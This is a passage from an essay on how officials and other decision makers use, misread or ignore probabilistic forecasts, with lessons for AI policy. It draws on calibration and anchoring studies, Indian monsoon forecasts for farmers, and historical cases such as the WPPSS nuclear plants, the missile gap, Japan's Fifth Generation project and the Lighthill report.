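US intelligence guidelines call for terms such as "likely" or "very unlikely" instead of percentages, partly because officials fear that a number would look more rigorous than the judgement behind it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested that concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They presented three hypothetical decisions, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid, to 208 officers and civilian officials at the National War College and to 1,458 people recruited online. Participants read the probabilities either as words or as percentages and rated their support for acting on a scale from 1 to 7.

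The percentages lowered support by 0.45 points among the online participants and by 0.10 among the officials, though the second drop could easily be chance. In a second military programme, 199 people read only the rescue scenario, and their average support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers. Their support for waiting to gather more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers did not make any of the three groups more willing to act overall.

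The rescue scenario suggests one possible reason, though this is a guess. Analysts thought it "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in the compound and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were. Someone who reads the percentages can multiply them and get 52%, while someone who reads only the words may think the rescue is fairly safe. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution came from clearer thinking or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

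The result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people trust a risk estimate more when it is a number, but it doesn't cover the case that worries them most, in which an official reads "10% chance of extinction" and supports a severe restriction. Both versions of each scenario also told readers that the judgements were subjective, which a real briefing might not do. And caution in these scenarios meant waiting, while precautions in AI policy usually require officials to act, so if numbers make officials reluctant to act, they could also make them reluctant to prepare.

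People had more trouble producing numbers than reading them. In another experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College group and 1,561 people online for the probability that each of 35 statements about world affairs was true. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, and people online who used percentages did 11% worse. The gap shrank to between 4% and 8% when the phrases were converted into numbers in other ways. The people using percentages were overconfident. Officials' percentages averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for the phrases. Among people who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference.

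*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have had better Brier scores if they had answered "50%" to every question.

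In some groups, Friedman gave a random half of the officials a short explanation before they started, with a chart showing how overconfident earlier officials had been. They spent about two minutes on it, and their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). The improvement is worth two minutes, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.250.

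These figures matter for the no-forecast policy because an official without a forecast usually relies on intuition. Suppose she feels that the dangerous capability has a 10% chance of arriving, so she decides not to spend 20 to avoid a loss of 100. If she is as poorly calibrated as the people in Friedman's sample, the real chance is 32%, and her decision costs 12 more on average than preparing. A mediocre forecast could easily improve on that. Real decisions may go better, since most of Friedman's questions were about present facts and were answered quickly. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made through their normal procedures, which found the analysts too cautious rather than too confident.

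### Anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an anchoring experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

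Anchoring has held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many well-known findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects were larger than in the original research and exceeded one standard deviation. Anchoring has been less reliable for prices. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated an experiment in which an arbitrary number changed how much people asked to be paid for listening to annoying sounds, and found a much smaller effect.

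Professionals' estimates are also pulled toward numbers they are shown. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987), a small number of estate agents in Tucson toured a house and valued it, using information packs that were identical except for the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $83,900 valued the house about $7,400 higher than those who saw $65,900. The difference was 41% of the gap between the two asking prices, compared with 48% for students. Few of the agents said they had relied on the asking price. Part of the effect may have been reasonable, since an asking price, unlike a spin of a wheel, usually contains some information about a house.

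An AI timeline is more like an asking price than a random number from a wheel. If one official hears "2027", another hears "2050", and the same 41% effect applies to the gap between those dates, their own estimates will end up more than nine years apart even if they started with the same opinion and read the same evidence. People with firm views may move much less. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument barely changed what specialists and superforecasters thought about extinction, but a minister hearing about the subject for the first time has no such firm view.

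People who use forecasts can learn to correct for anchoring bias. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, found that economists' forecasts of monthly US statistics stayed too close to recent months' figures. Bond traders seemed to allow for this bias, since bond prices reacted only to the part of each forecast error that it did not predict. But the traders had hundreds of past forecasts to learn from.

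### Farmers and the monsoon

The best field evidence comes from a trial of forecasts of when the monsoon would reach Telangana, in southern India. Farmers there choose their land, seed and crops before the rain arrives, and a late start usually means a poorer season. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast about 40 days ahead, an offer of insurance, or neither. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* that 497 households in 100 villages got the forecast, while 495 households in another 100 villages got neither the forecast nor the insurance offer.

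The forecast was for an average year, with the monsoon starting between 11 and 19 June. Some farmers had expected the rain up to four weeks earlier than others, so the forecast was bad news for some and good news for others. Farmers who got it ended up with beliefs 26% closer to the actual start date than farmers in the comparison villages. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives fuller figures on what the farmers then did.

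| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast implied | Change in land farmed | Change in overall farm investment | Change in farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | A worse season | −22% | −0.08 standard deviations | −$400 |
| An average monsoon | What they expected | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| A late monsoon | A better season | +21% | +0.31 standard deviations | −$65 |

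The changes are relative to farmers in the comparison villages who started with similar expectations. The evidence that farmers invested more after good news is strong. The evidence that the investment index fell after bad news is weak on its own, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, but the cut in land is clear. The difference between the responses to good and bad news is very unlikely to be chance.

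How much farmers gained is less certain. Food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an index of household welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, but both results are only just statistically significant. Farm profits did not rise in any group. Farmers who had planted more after good news lost more of their crop to floods in July, and Burlig and colleagues find the expected pattern of profits among farmers who were not flooded. The forecast predicted when the rain would start, not whether it would later flood the fields.

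Underinvestment may instead explain the fall in profit after bad news. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) estimate that Indian farmers invest about a third of what would maximise their expected profits, mainly because they cannot insure against bad weather. A forecast that persuades such a farmer to plant less can lower his profits even if it is accurate, though he also has less at risk.

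The trial covered one season, in which the forecast was right, so it cannot show what happens to farmers when the forecast is wrong. Tests on the previous 50 years put the forecast's accuracy at about 73%.

*Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019) examined the India Meteorological Department's forecasts of total monsoon rainfall. Between 1999 and 2006, the correlation between these forecasts and the rain that fell in 212 villages was only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The forecasts were more accurate in some regions than others, and the farmers seemed to know it. The paper found that a pessimistic forecast cut investment at planting time by more than 18% in villages where the forecasts had skill, and by 4.4% where they had little.

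Where the forecasts had skill, a correct one raised farm profits by 11.5% and an incorrect one lowered them by the same amount. The average gain would therefore be 2.3% if forecasts were right 60% of the time (0.6 × 11.5 − 0.4 × 11.5), and zero if they were right half the time. Farmers who used skilled forecasts also had profits that varied more from year to year, because they had risked more on the forecasts. Rosenzweig and Udry quote a news report about a farmer in Maharashtra, Laxman Vishwanath Wadale, who spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser after the department stood by its prediction of a normal monsoon, but rainfall was 22% below normal.

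The farmers in villages where the forecast had low skill protected themselves by mostly ignoring it. They could do this because they had seen many forecasts and the monsoons that followed. An official has no such experience with AGI forecasts. If she takes one at face value, she is like a farmer who has just moved to one of those villages and trusts the forecast.

### Ceará and southern Africa

Governments and banks have also acted on seasonal forecasts, affecting people who had no say in the decision. In 1992, forecasters in Ceará, a state in Brazil's dry northeast, warned of a drought, and the state government urged farmers to plant fast-ripening seed and began to save water. Rainfall was 27% below average, but the grain harvest was still about 82% of normal. In 1987, with rainfall 30% below average and no such campaign, the harvest was about 15% of normal. Advocates of climate forecasting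 often cite this comparison, but comparing two years isn't enough to separate the effect of the campaign from other differences, such as whether the rain came at the right time for the crops.

The state then made forecasters part of its farm policy through Hora de Plantar ("time to plant"), a programme that distributed improved seed when the state weather agency advised that the soil was wet enough. Many farmers preferred to sow at the first rains and resented the delay. Lemos and colleagues (2002), in *The Use of Seasonal Climate Forecasting in Policymaking*, concluded that the forecasts were not accurate or clear enough to be much use to small farmers, who were often too poor to change their plans anyway. They saw more promise in giving officials early warning of the need for drought relief.

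In September 1997, during one of the strongest El Niño events on record, southern African forecasters forecast higher-than-usual odds of below-normal rain for much of the region in the later part of the rainy season. They did not rule out normal rain, but newspapers reported that a drought was on its way. Governments and aid agencies planned for food shortages. Banks in Zimbabwe cut their lending to farmers, and many farmers planted less. Rainfall was then close to normal over much of the region. Zimbabwe's harvest fell, but the country's currency also crashed that November, so the forecast was not the only possible cause.

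Refusing loans may have made sense for the banks. A bank that refuses a loan gives up a little interest, while one that lends before a drought can lose the whole sum. Its cost-loss ratio is therefore low, and a modest chance of drought is enough to justify refusing. But a farmer who is refused credit loses a season's crop if the rain comes. The governments' plans, by contrast, cost little when they proved unnecessary. As with the banks, a forecast could lead an insurer to withdraw cover from firms that use AI, or a ministry to close a training course for a job that a forecaster expects to disappear. If the forecast is wrong, most of the loss will fall on other people.

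### Ignored forecasts and false alarms

Many decision makers don't use forecasts. J-PAL reports that fewer than one in ten farmers in Telangana received weather information from the government or its farm advisers. Jina told IPS News that few of the farmers his team spoke to were using any forecast of when the monsoon would begin locally.

Officials with better access also ignore forecasts. Rayner, Lach and Ingram (2005), in *Weather Forecasts Are for Wimps*, interviewed water managers in three parts of the United States and found that they rarely used seasonal climate forecasts. Managers won no praise for trying something new and were noticed mainly when the water supply failed, so they kept to established routines. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted proposals to score their accuracy, arguing that the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.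 Without scores, readers of their reports have no good way to learn how much to trust them.

False alarms give people another reason to stop listening to forecasts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss model to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each spend an hour chasing a wolf, at $10 an hour, they lose $60 of work. A wolf that reaches the flock kills perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his cries are false. The villagers stopped responding when about two out of three cries had been false.

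Roulston and Smith then add the villagers' impatience to the model. In the simplest version, the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster issues it. If he warns at 10%, one person in ten responds. For example, the precaution might cost 10 and the loss might be 100.

| Policy | Average cost |
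|---|---|
| Never take the precaution | 50 |
| Warn at 10%, and 10% of people respond | 46 |
| Warn at 59%, and 59% of people respond | 33 |
| Warn at 10%, and everyone responds | 9.5 |
| Take the precaution every time, without a forecast | 10 |

If people tire of false alarms, the best threshold for a warning rises from 10% to 59%. Roulston and Smith point out that this is close to the 60% at which Britain's Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather. But taking the precaution routinely, as in the last row, costs much less than either warning system that people half obey. When a precaution is this cheap, a government does better to make it routine than to wait for a warning.

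The rule that links obedience with the threshold is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say that the real relationship is poorly understood. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, provide some evidence from real warnings. They estimated that an American tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people in areas where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher.

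People can also lose trust in a forecast through bad luck. In *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009), Antony Millner models users who don't know a forecast's record and learn from experience, relying on it more after it has helped them and less after it hasn't. They get less value from it than the standard cost-loss model predicts. The shortfall is greatest when the forecast's skill and the user's cost-loss ratio are both intermediate.

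A forecast does less harm and less good when decision makers sometimes ignore it. Suppose ministers have only a one in four chance of acting on a forecast. In the running example, following the weak forecast lost 1.2 on average, so the expected loss falls to 0.3. The good forecast's expected saving falls from 8.8 to 2.2. Critics of AI forecasting who fear that a bad forecast will drive policy, and advocates who expect a good one to transform it, may therefore both overestimate how much forecasts matter. This calculation assumes that ministers are equally likely to ignore a forecast whatever its content. A minister who acts only on the forecasts that suit her learns nothing new from them and uses them only to support what she already wanted to do.

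### Stating the uncertainty

Forecasters often leave out uncertainty because they expect the public to misunderstand it. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments that tested this expectation. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a large penalty if they froze. Some saw only a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Others also saw the probability of freezing, or a recommendation to salt or not.

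People who saw the probability salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not, and they trusted the forecasts more. When the experimenters made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act on it, while the probability helped others keep making good choices. In a later experiment on the same task, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that slightly reducing the number of false alarms did little to improve compliance or the quality of decisions, but adding a probability improved both.

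The participants made the same choice many times and saw the results, so they could learn how much to rely on a forecast of "30%". A minister who will decide only once about an AI capability can't learn this way. Small farmers get only one chance a year, but Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005) found that explanation helped them. Subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe who had attended a short workshop on the seasonal forecast were more likely to use it than those who had heard it in other ways. Farmers who changed their methods because of the forecast had better harvests, though they may also have been better farmers.

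Readers cannot tell from a probability alone how solid it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts who report "low confidence" may mean any of three things: that they have little reliable evidence, that reasonable people disagree about the probability, or that their estimate could soon change. Readers need to know which of these an analyst means.

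In 2007, US analysts were almost certain that a reactor site in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme, but they could not find the rest of the programme and reported low confidence. President Bush decided not to bomb it. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so the government could keep collecting information. In the spring of 2011, analysts were much less sure that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The estimates given to President Obama ranged from 60% to 95%. But his officials had run out of ways to learn more, and delay made it more likely that the occupants would leave, so he ordered the raid.

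Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials notice such differences. They gave 223 officials at the National War College three short scenarios and varied the probability, the amount of reliable evidence, the disagreement among analysts, and whether more study could change the estimate. All four affected the officials' answers. The table shows average support for delaying, on a scale from 1 to 7.

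| | More study could change the estimate | More study would not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Officials were much more willing to act when the analysts agreed and had nothing more to learn. When the analysts expected to learn more, disagreement among them made little difference. These reactions are sensible, but officials can have them only if forecasters report whether they agree and whether they expect to learn more. A forecast of "likely by 2027" also leaves out how far the forecasters' dates have moved in recent months, which would help an official judge whether the estimate may soon move again.

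### Forecasts for each policy

Farmers need only one forecast of when the monsoon will arrive because they cannot change it, but a government deciding whether to license AI developers needs a forecast for each choice because its decision may change the risk. It cannot tell from a single figure such as "20% chance of a serious accident by 2031" whether licensing would help.

Asking "What is the chance of an accident if we introduce licensing?" can also mislead. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks worrying signs are as likely as not to appear next year, and licensing would reduce the risk of an accident either way.

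| | Worrying signs | No worrying signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident without licensing | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident with licensing | 30% | 5% |

She also thinks the government has an 80% chance of introducing licensing if the signs appear and a 20% chance if they don't. If she hears that licensing has gone ahead, she infers that the signs have probably appeared. Her probability of an accident is therefore 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, or 25%, with licensing and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%, without it. A minister who compares the two figures will conclude that licensing causes accidents.

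The solution is to ask the forecaster what would happen if the government chose by tossing a coin today. The decision would then be unrelated to the signs, and the forecaster would answer 17.5% with licensing and 25% without it. These answers are harder to score than ordinary forecasts because they are judgements about cause and effect, and nobody will observe the outcome of the policy the government rejects. But they answer the question the minister has to decide.

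### Commissioning and presenting a forecast

Decision makers should ask for a forecast of the quantity their decision depends on. India's official forecast of the monsoon's start predicts when it will reach Kerala, which is a poor guide to when it will reach the rest of the country. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tests six AI weather models on the local start date, because farmers need that date when they plant. An agency considering a ten-year contract for call-centre staff should ask how many calls people will still have to answer in year five, rather than when AGI will arrive.

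It helps for everyone involved in a decision to write down their own estimate, the threshold at which they would act, and what they would do without a forecast, all before the forecast comes in. Each person then has a starting point other than the forecaster's number, and the group can check afterwards whether the forecast changed anything. It would also be useful to spend two minutes of the same meeting on how overconfident officials usually are.

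Decision makers can ask several forecasters, separately, for a probability under each policy rather than a yes or no. Each forecaster would assume that the choice of policy reveals nothing about the state of the world. Decision makers can also ask for each forecaster's record on similar questions, or an admission that there is none. If other people will act on the forecast, decision makers can find out who would be harmed by a mistake, as Zimbabwe's farmers were when the banks stopped lending.

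Present the result on one page, with the threshold beside the probability. For the running example, with invented figures, it might read:

The forecast is a 30% chance that the capability will arrive by the end of 2031 under the present rules, and a 25% chance with licensing. Preparing is worth its cost if the chance is above 20%. The nine forecasters gave between 8% and 55% under the present rules, and two were below 20%. Their estimates rest mostly on judgement, since nothing closely comparable has happened before. Test results due in March could change the estimate by up to ten points either way. Of 50 earlier events to which these forecasters gave a 20% to 40% chance, 17 happened.

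In 1997, a forecast that the odds of a dry season had shifted became a forecast of drought by the time it reached the newspapers, which is a reason to pass on the original forecast page intact. It also helps to ask a minister to repeat the forecast in her own words before she decides. If she is told there is a 30% chance and answers "so it's not going to happen", she has taken 30% to mean zero, and the forecast needs another explanation before anyone acts on it.

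## What happened when governments acted on wrong technology forecasts

In 1997, Zimbabwe's banks cut their lending because they feared a drought that did not come, but they could lend again the next season. Electricity customers in the northwestern United States have been paying since 1978 for nuclear plants that were started partly because of a wrong forecast, and two of those plants never ran. Both forecasts were poor, but people committed much more to the second.

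### Electricity demand and five nuclear plants

In the 1960s the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from dams on the Columbia River, began warning that its region would run short of electricity. In 1968 it and its customers announced a plan to build 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants by 1990, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of local public utilities, took on five of the nuclear plants.

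A committee of the region's utilities published the official forecast every year by adding up what each utility expected to sell. Some utilities hired consultants, some guessed, and Bonneville made the forecasts for about 100 small ones. The regional total that Bonneville quoted to small utilities therefore included its own forecasts. Most forecasters extended recent growth of about 5% a year and assumed that people would keep buying electricity as prices rose.

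Nobody attached a probability to the forecast. Bonneville called it the "best available tool" and worried that it might be too low. Congressional auditors found no sign that the agency had ever evaluated the methods behind the forecast (GAO, *Bonneville Power Administration And Rural Electrification Administration Actions And Activities*, 1982).

The SEC (1988), the US regulator of financial markets, later compared the forecasts with the region's actual electricity use, which averaged 14,830 megawatts in the twelve months of 1980–81.

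| Year of the forecast | Forecast for 1980–81 (average megawatts) | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 18,257 | 23% |
| 1975 | 17,674 | 19% |
| 1976 | 17,399 | 17% |
| 1977 | 16,978 | 14% |
| 1978 | 16,611 | 12% |
| 1979 | 16,460 | 11% |
| 1980 | 16,293 | 10% |

The forecasters cut their figure six times in a row, and it was still 10% too high in the last year. If cuts and increases had been equally likely, the chance of six cuts in a row would have been 1 in 64, so anyone who compared the old forecasts could have guessed that the current one was also too high. The Supply System's documents for investors included only the newest forecast each year.

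Forecasters elsewhere in the country made the same mistake. In 1977 American utilities expected demand to grow by 5.7% a year over the next decade. They lowered that forecast every year for eight years, to 2.2% in 1985, according to NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief from a US government energy laboratory. Actual growth in the 1980s was about 3%. A utility that plans for 5.7% growth and gets 3% has 30% more capacity than it needs after ten years. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the national figures from 1974 to 1983, suggests that forecasters failed to foresee the economic slowdown and either expected higher prices to be temporary or underestimated how much those prices would reduce demand.

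For the first three plants, Bonneville promised to cover the debt from its own revenue. A 1972 change in tax rules prevented it from doing the same for the fourth and fifth, so the utilities had to take the risk themselves. In November 1974 Bonneville's head, Donald Hodel, wrote that any utility needing more power in the mid-1980s would have to sign up immediately. In June 1976 Bonneville gave its customers formal notice that it could not meet their future growth. A month later, 88 public utilities signed contracts to pay for plants 4 and 5 whether or not they were completed. Several told the GAO that the notice had strongly influenced their decision.

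The estimated cost of the two plants then rose from $2.25 billion to almost $12 billion, according to the SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988). By its last bond sale in March 1981, the Supply System had borrowed the entire original budget, and the plants were 16% and 11% complete. Its managers halted work in May, citing the cost and a new regional forecast that was lower than the previous one by about as much as the two plants would have produced. They cancelled both in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's utilities had never had the authority to sign such contracts, and in August the Supply System defaulted. Bondholders eventually got about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

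The Supply System finished one of the other three plants. Bonneville raised its rates more than sixfold between 1979 and 1983, largely to pay for the plants. In November 2019, Bonneville still owed $2.3 billion, including interest, for the two unfinished plants.

The forecast was only one cause of this loss. The SEC's staff attributes the default itself to the court rulings, and the Supply System also managed construction badly while interest rates reached record levels. But the Supply System started plants 4 and 5 because of the expected shortage, and once that expectation had faded, neither the utilities nor Bonneville's industrial customers would pay to keep the projects going.

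It is harder to say what the utilities would have done without the forecast. The forecast mostly extended recent growth in a straight line, and a utility manager without it would probably have assumed the same thing. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer on the other side of the country, had 17 reactors under construction in 1978 and had deferred eight of them by 1982. Bonneville's forecast probably did most of its damage by turning a common assumption into an official warning with a deadline, which small utilities lacked the staff to question.

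Seattle's experience shows that the demand forecast could have been questioned at the time. The city's utility had planned to take a tenth of plants 4 and 5 until an environmental group sued, and the city settled by paying for an independent study of its own future demand. The study found that people would use less electricity as the price rose, and that conservation could replace much of the new supply. In July 1976, the month the 88 utilities signed, the city council voted to stay out. Bonneville received a similar warning just before the signing deadline, when its own consultants reported that conservation could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power, but it held the study back until October.

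### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 the agencies lowered their estimate to between 140 and 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number at 10 to 25, which was still somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

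The 1957 figure was an estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Americans compared it with the number their own government planned to build, which made the gap look far wider. The Defense Department did not begin estimating the probable Soviet force as well until January 1960.

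The agencies did state some confidence in the 1960 figure. Every member of the board that approved it thought more than 200 launchers unlikely, according to the text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. They were right about the upper limit, but the true number was less than a fifth of the lower limit.

American intelligence analysts knew the Soviet missile's range and probable accuracy from radar and other monitoring of test flights, but they had almost no evidence of how many the Soviet Union was making. In an unpublished briefing note drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that his staff would have preferred not to estimate numbers at all. But because the threat was so grave, he wrote, "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Arrow's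 colleagues were given much the same reason for continuing their monthly weather forecasts.

The analysts also decided that failing to find missile sites did not show that there were none. That is true, but a failed search still makes a large force less likely. Suppose they thought a large force and a small one equally likely, and that their searches would have found sites 60% of the time if the force was large and 10% if it was small. Finding nothing should then have lowered the probability of a large force from 50% to 31% (0.2/0.65).

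The agencies had the same evidence, but the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, usually argued for higher estimates of Soviet missiles and the Army for lower ones. Senator John F. Kennedy, running for president, preferred the Air Force's figures, and Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that suggested lower numbers, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*.

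In the years after Sputnik, the US government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, as Bird and Bird describe in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. When Kennedy took office in 1961, he sped up the building of Polaris missile submarines and doubled production capacity for the new Minuteman ICBM. Newspapers were already reporting that his own defence study had found no evidence of a missile gap, as Reeves recalls in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. Then satellite photographs and other new evidence let US intelligence agencies positively identify Soviet missile bases for the first time. In September they wrote in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) that their estimates now had a firmer basis than ever before.

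The build-up continued. That month Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, sent Kennedy his plans for 1963 to 1967 in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers and would have 200 to 400 by mid-1964, or about 850 on the Air Force's most pessimistic view. He recommended raising the number of American ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 by 1967. He also wanted enough factory capacity to make more than 60 Minutemen a month, in case the Soviet Union built faster than anyone expected.

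McNamara had reasons that did not depend on a missile gap. He wanted enough missiles to survive a surprise attack and still destroy military targets, and the possible loss was so large that even a small chance of a Soviet build-up could justify a costly precaution. The better estimate probably did restrain him. The Air Force and Navy had asked for 3,569 missiles and additional aircraft. He refused the extra missiles, which together with the aircraft would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. That refusal would have been much harder to defend if the Soviet Union had really had 200 launchers.

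Accounts differ on how many missiles the United States would have built without the wrong forecast. It had begun the Polaris and Minuteman programmes before the 1960 estimate. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that, with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. Desmond Ball, a historian of the build-up, gave more weight to bargaining between McNamara, the Air Force and Congress in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980). If Ball is right, the forecast mainly gave an argument to people who already wanted more missiles.

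The Americans could have forecast better with the intelligence they had. British intelligence worked from very similar raw material and estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, though it did poorly for much of the period on shorter-range missiles. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat scenarios, and prepare for plausible and serious futures without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. The missile gap is evidence that governments also need to judge likelihood, because each service could describe a plausible and serious future that called for more of its own weapons. Someone still had to decide how likely each future was before choosing between 1,887 missiles and 3,569.

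### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. It set up a research institute the next year. The engineers chose to build machines that would run many steps of logical deduction at once, and aimed for 100 million to a billion steps a second.

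Many people abroad took the ministry's goal as a prediction. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the industry. Governments and companies responded quickly. *Project START* lists the American industry consortium MCC, the European programme ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey programme as responses to the challenge. The US defence research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes the decade of investment in both countries as unprecedented. DARPA spent about $1 billion over that decade. The British government put £200 million into Alvey and industry added £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986).

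The Japanese engineers built parallel machines that reached the lower end of their speed target, but few customers wanted them. Ordinary processors had improved so fast that specialized logic machines offered little advantage. The project also had not produced computers that could converse or translate as planned. In 1992, after spending more than $400 million, the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

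The Western programmes also missed many of their aims. DARPA had promised a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, but in 1987 a new manager cut much of the agency's AI work. Alvey did not save Britain's computer industry, and in 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of ICL, the largest British computer maker. People who had feared Japanese competition in computers were partly right, but the competition did not come from logic machines.

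This mistake cost little compared with the nuclear plants. Agencies paid out the money in stages, so DARPA could stop funding projects that disappointed it. Much of the money went on training researchers, and on joint work between universities and firms that had some value whatever Japan did. The benefit of the forecast is uncertain, because the United States might have funded some of this work anyway. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe DARPA officials who had their own plans for such a programme and found Japan useful in persuading Congress. Britain, however, would probably have spent much less without the Japanese announcement, because its government had been cutting public spending and had given AI little support for most of a decade.

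### The Lighthill report

Britain had neglected AI partly because of an earlier, pessimistic forecast. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and it published his report in 1973. He accepted two kinds of work as useful, automating specific industrial tasks and using computers to study the brain, and expected them to separate and become part of neighbouring fields. He had little hope for the work that was supposed to connect them, which was mostly on general-purpose robots. He argued that programs that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively.

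Lighthill gave no probabilities, but he bluntly criticized past work and did not expect future work to be much better. The council reduced its support, and the robotics group at Edinburgh, the strongest in the country, lost much of its funding. Research continued at a few universities. The Alvey programme restored funding ten years later, but by then some researchers had gone abroad.

Lighthill was right that programs of the kind he criticised would not grow into general intelligence, and that useful household robots would not arrive in the twentieth century. But he was wrong to treat the limits of existing methods as a reason to expect little from the field. A funding body that follows such a forecast also makes it harder to refute, because cutting funding removes some of the people who might have found better methods.

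The council printed replies from AI researchers and other scientists alongside the report, and the BBC broadcast a debate between Lighthill and three of his critics. But the historian Jon Agar shows in *What Is Science For?* (2020) that the council had given Lighthill an early steer, so the report was less independent than it looked. American agencies also cut AI research in the mid-1970s, without instruction from Lighthill. The council would quite possibly have made some of the same cuts without his report, though it would have had a weaker excuse for them.

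Geoffrey Hinton was a student at Edinburgh when the report came out, working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples. He later had trouble finding funding in Britain and left for the United States. His own best-known forecast was too optimistic about AI.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He called it "completely obvious" that neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

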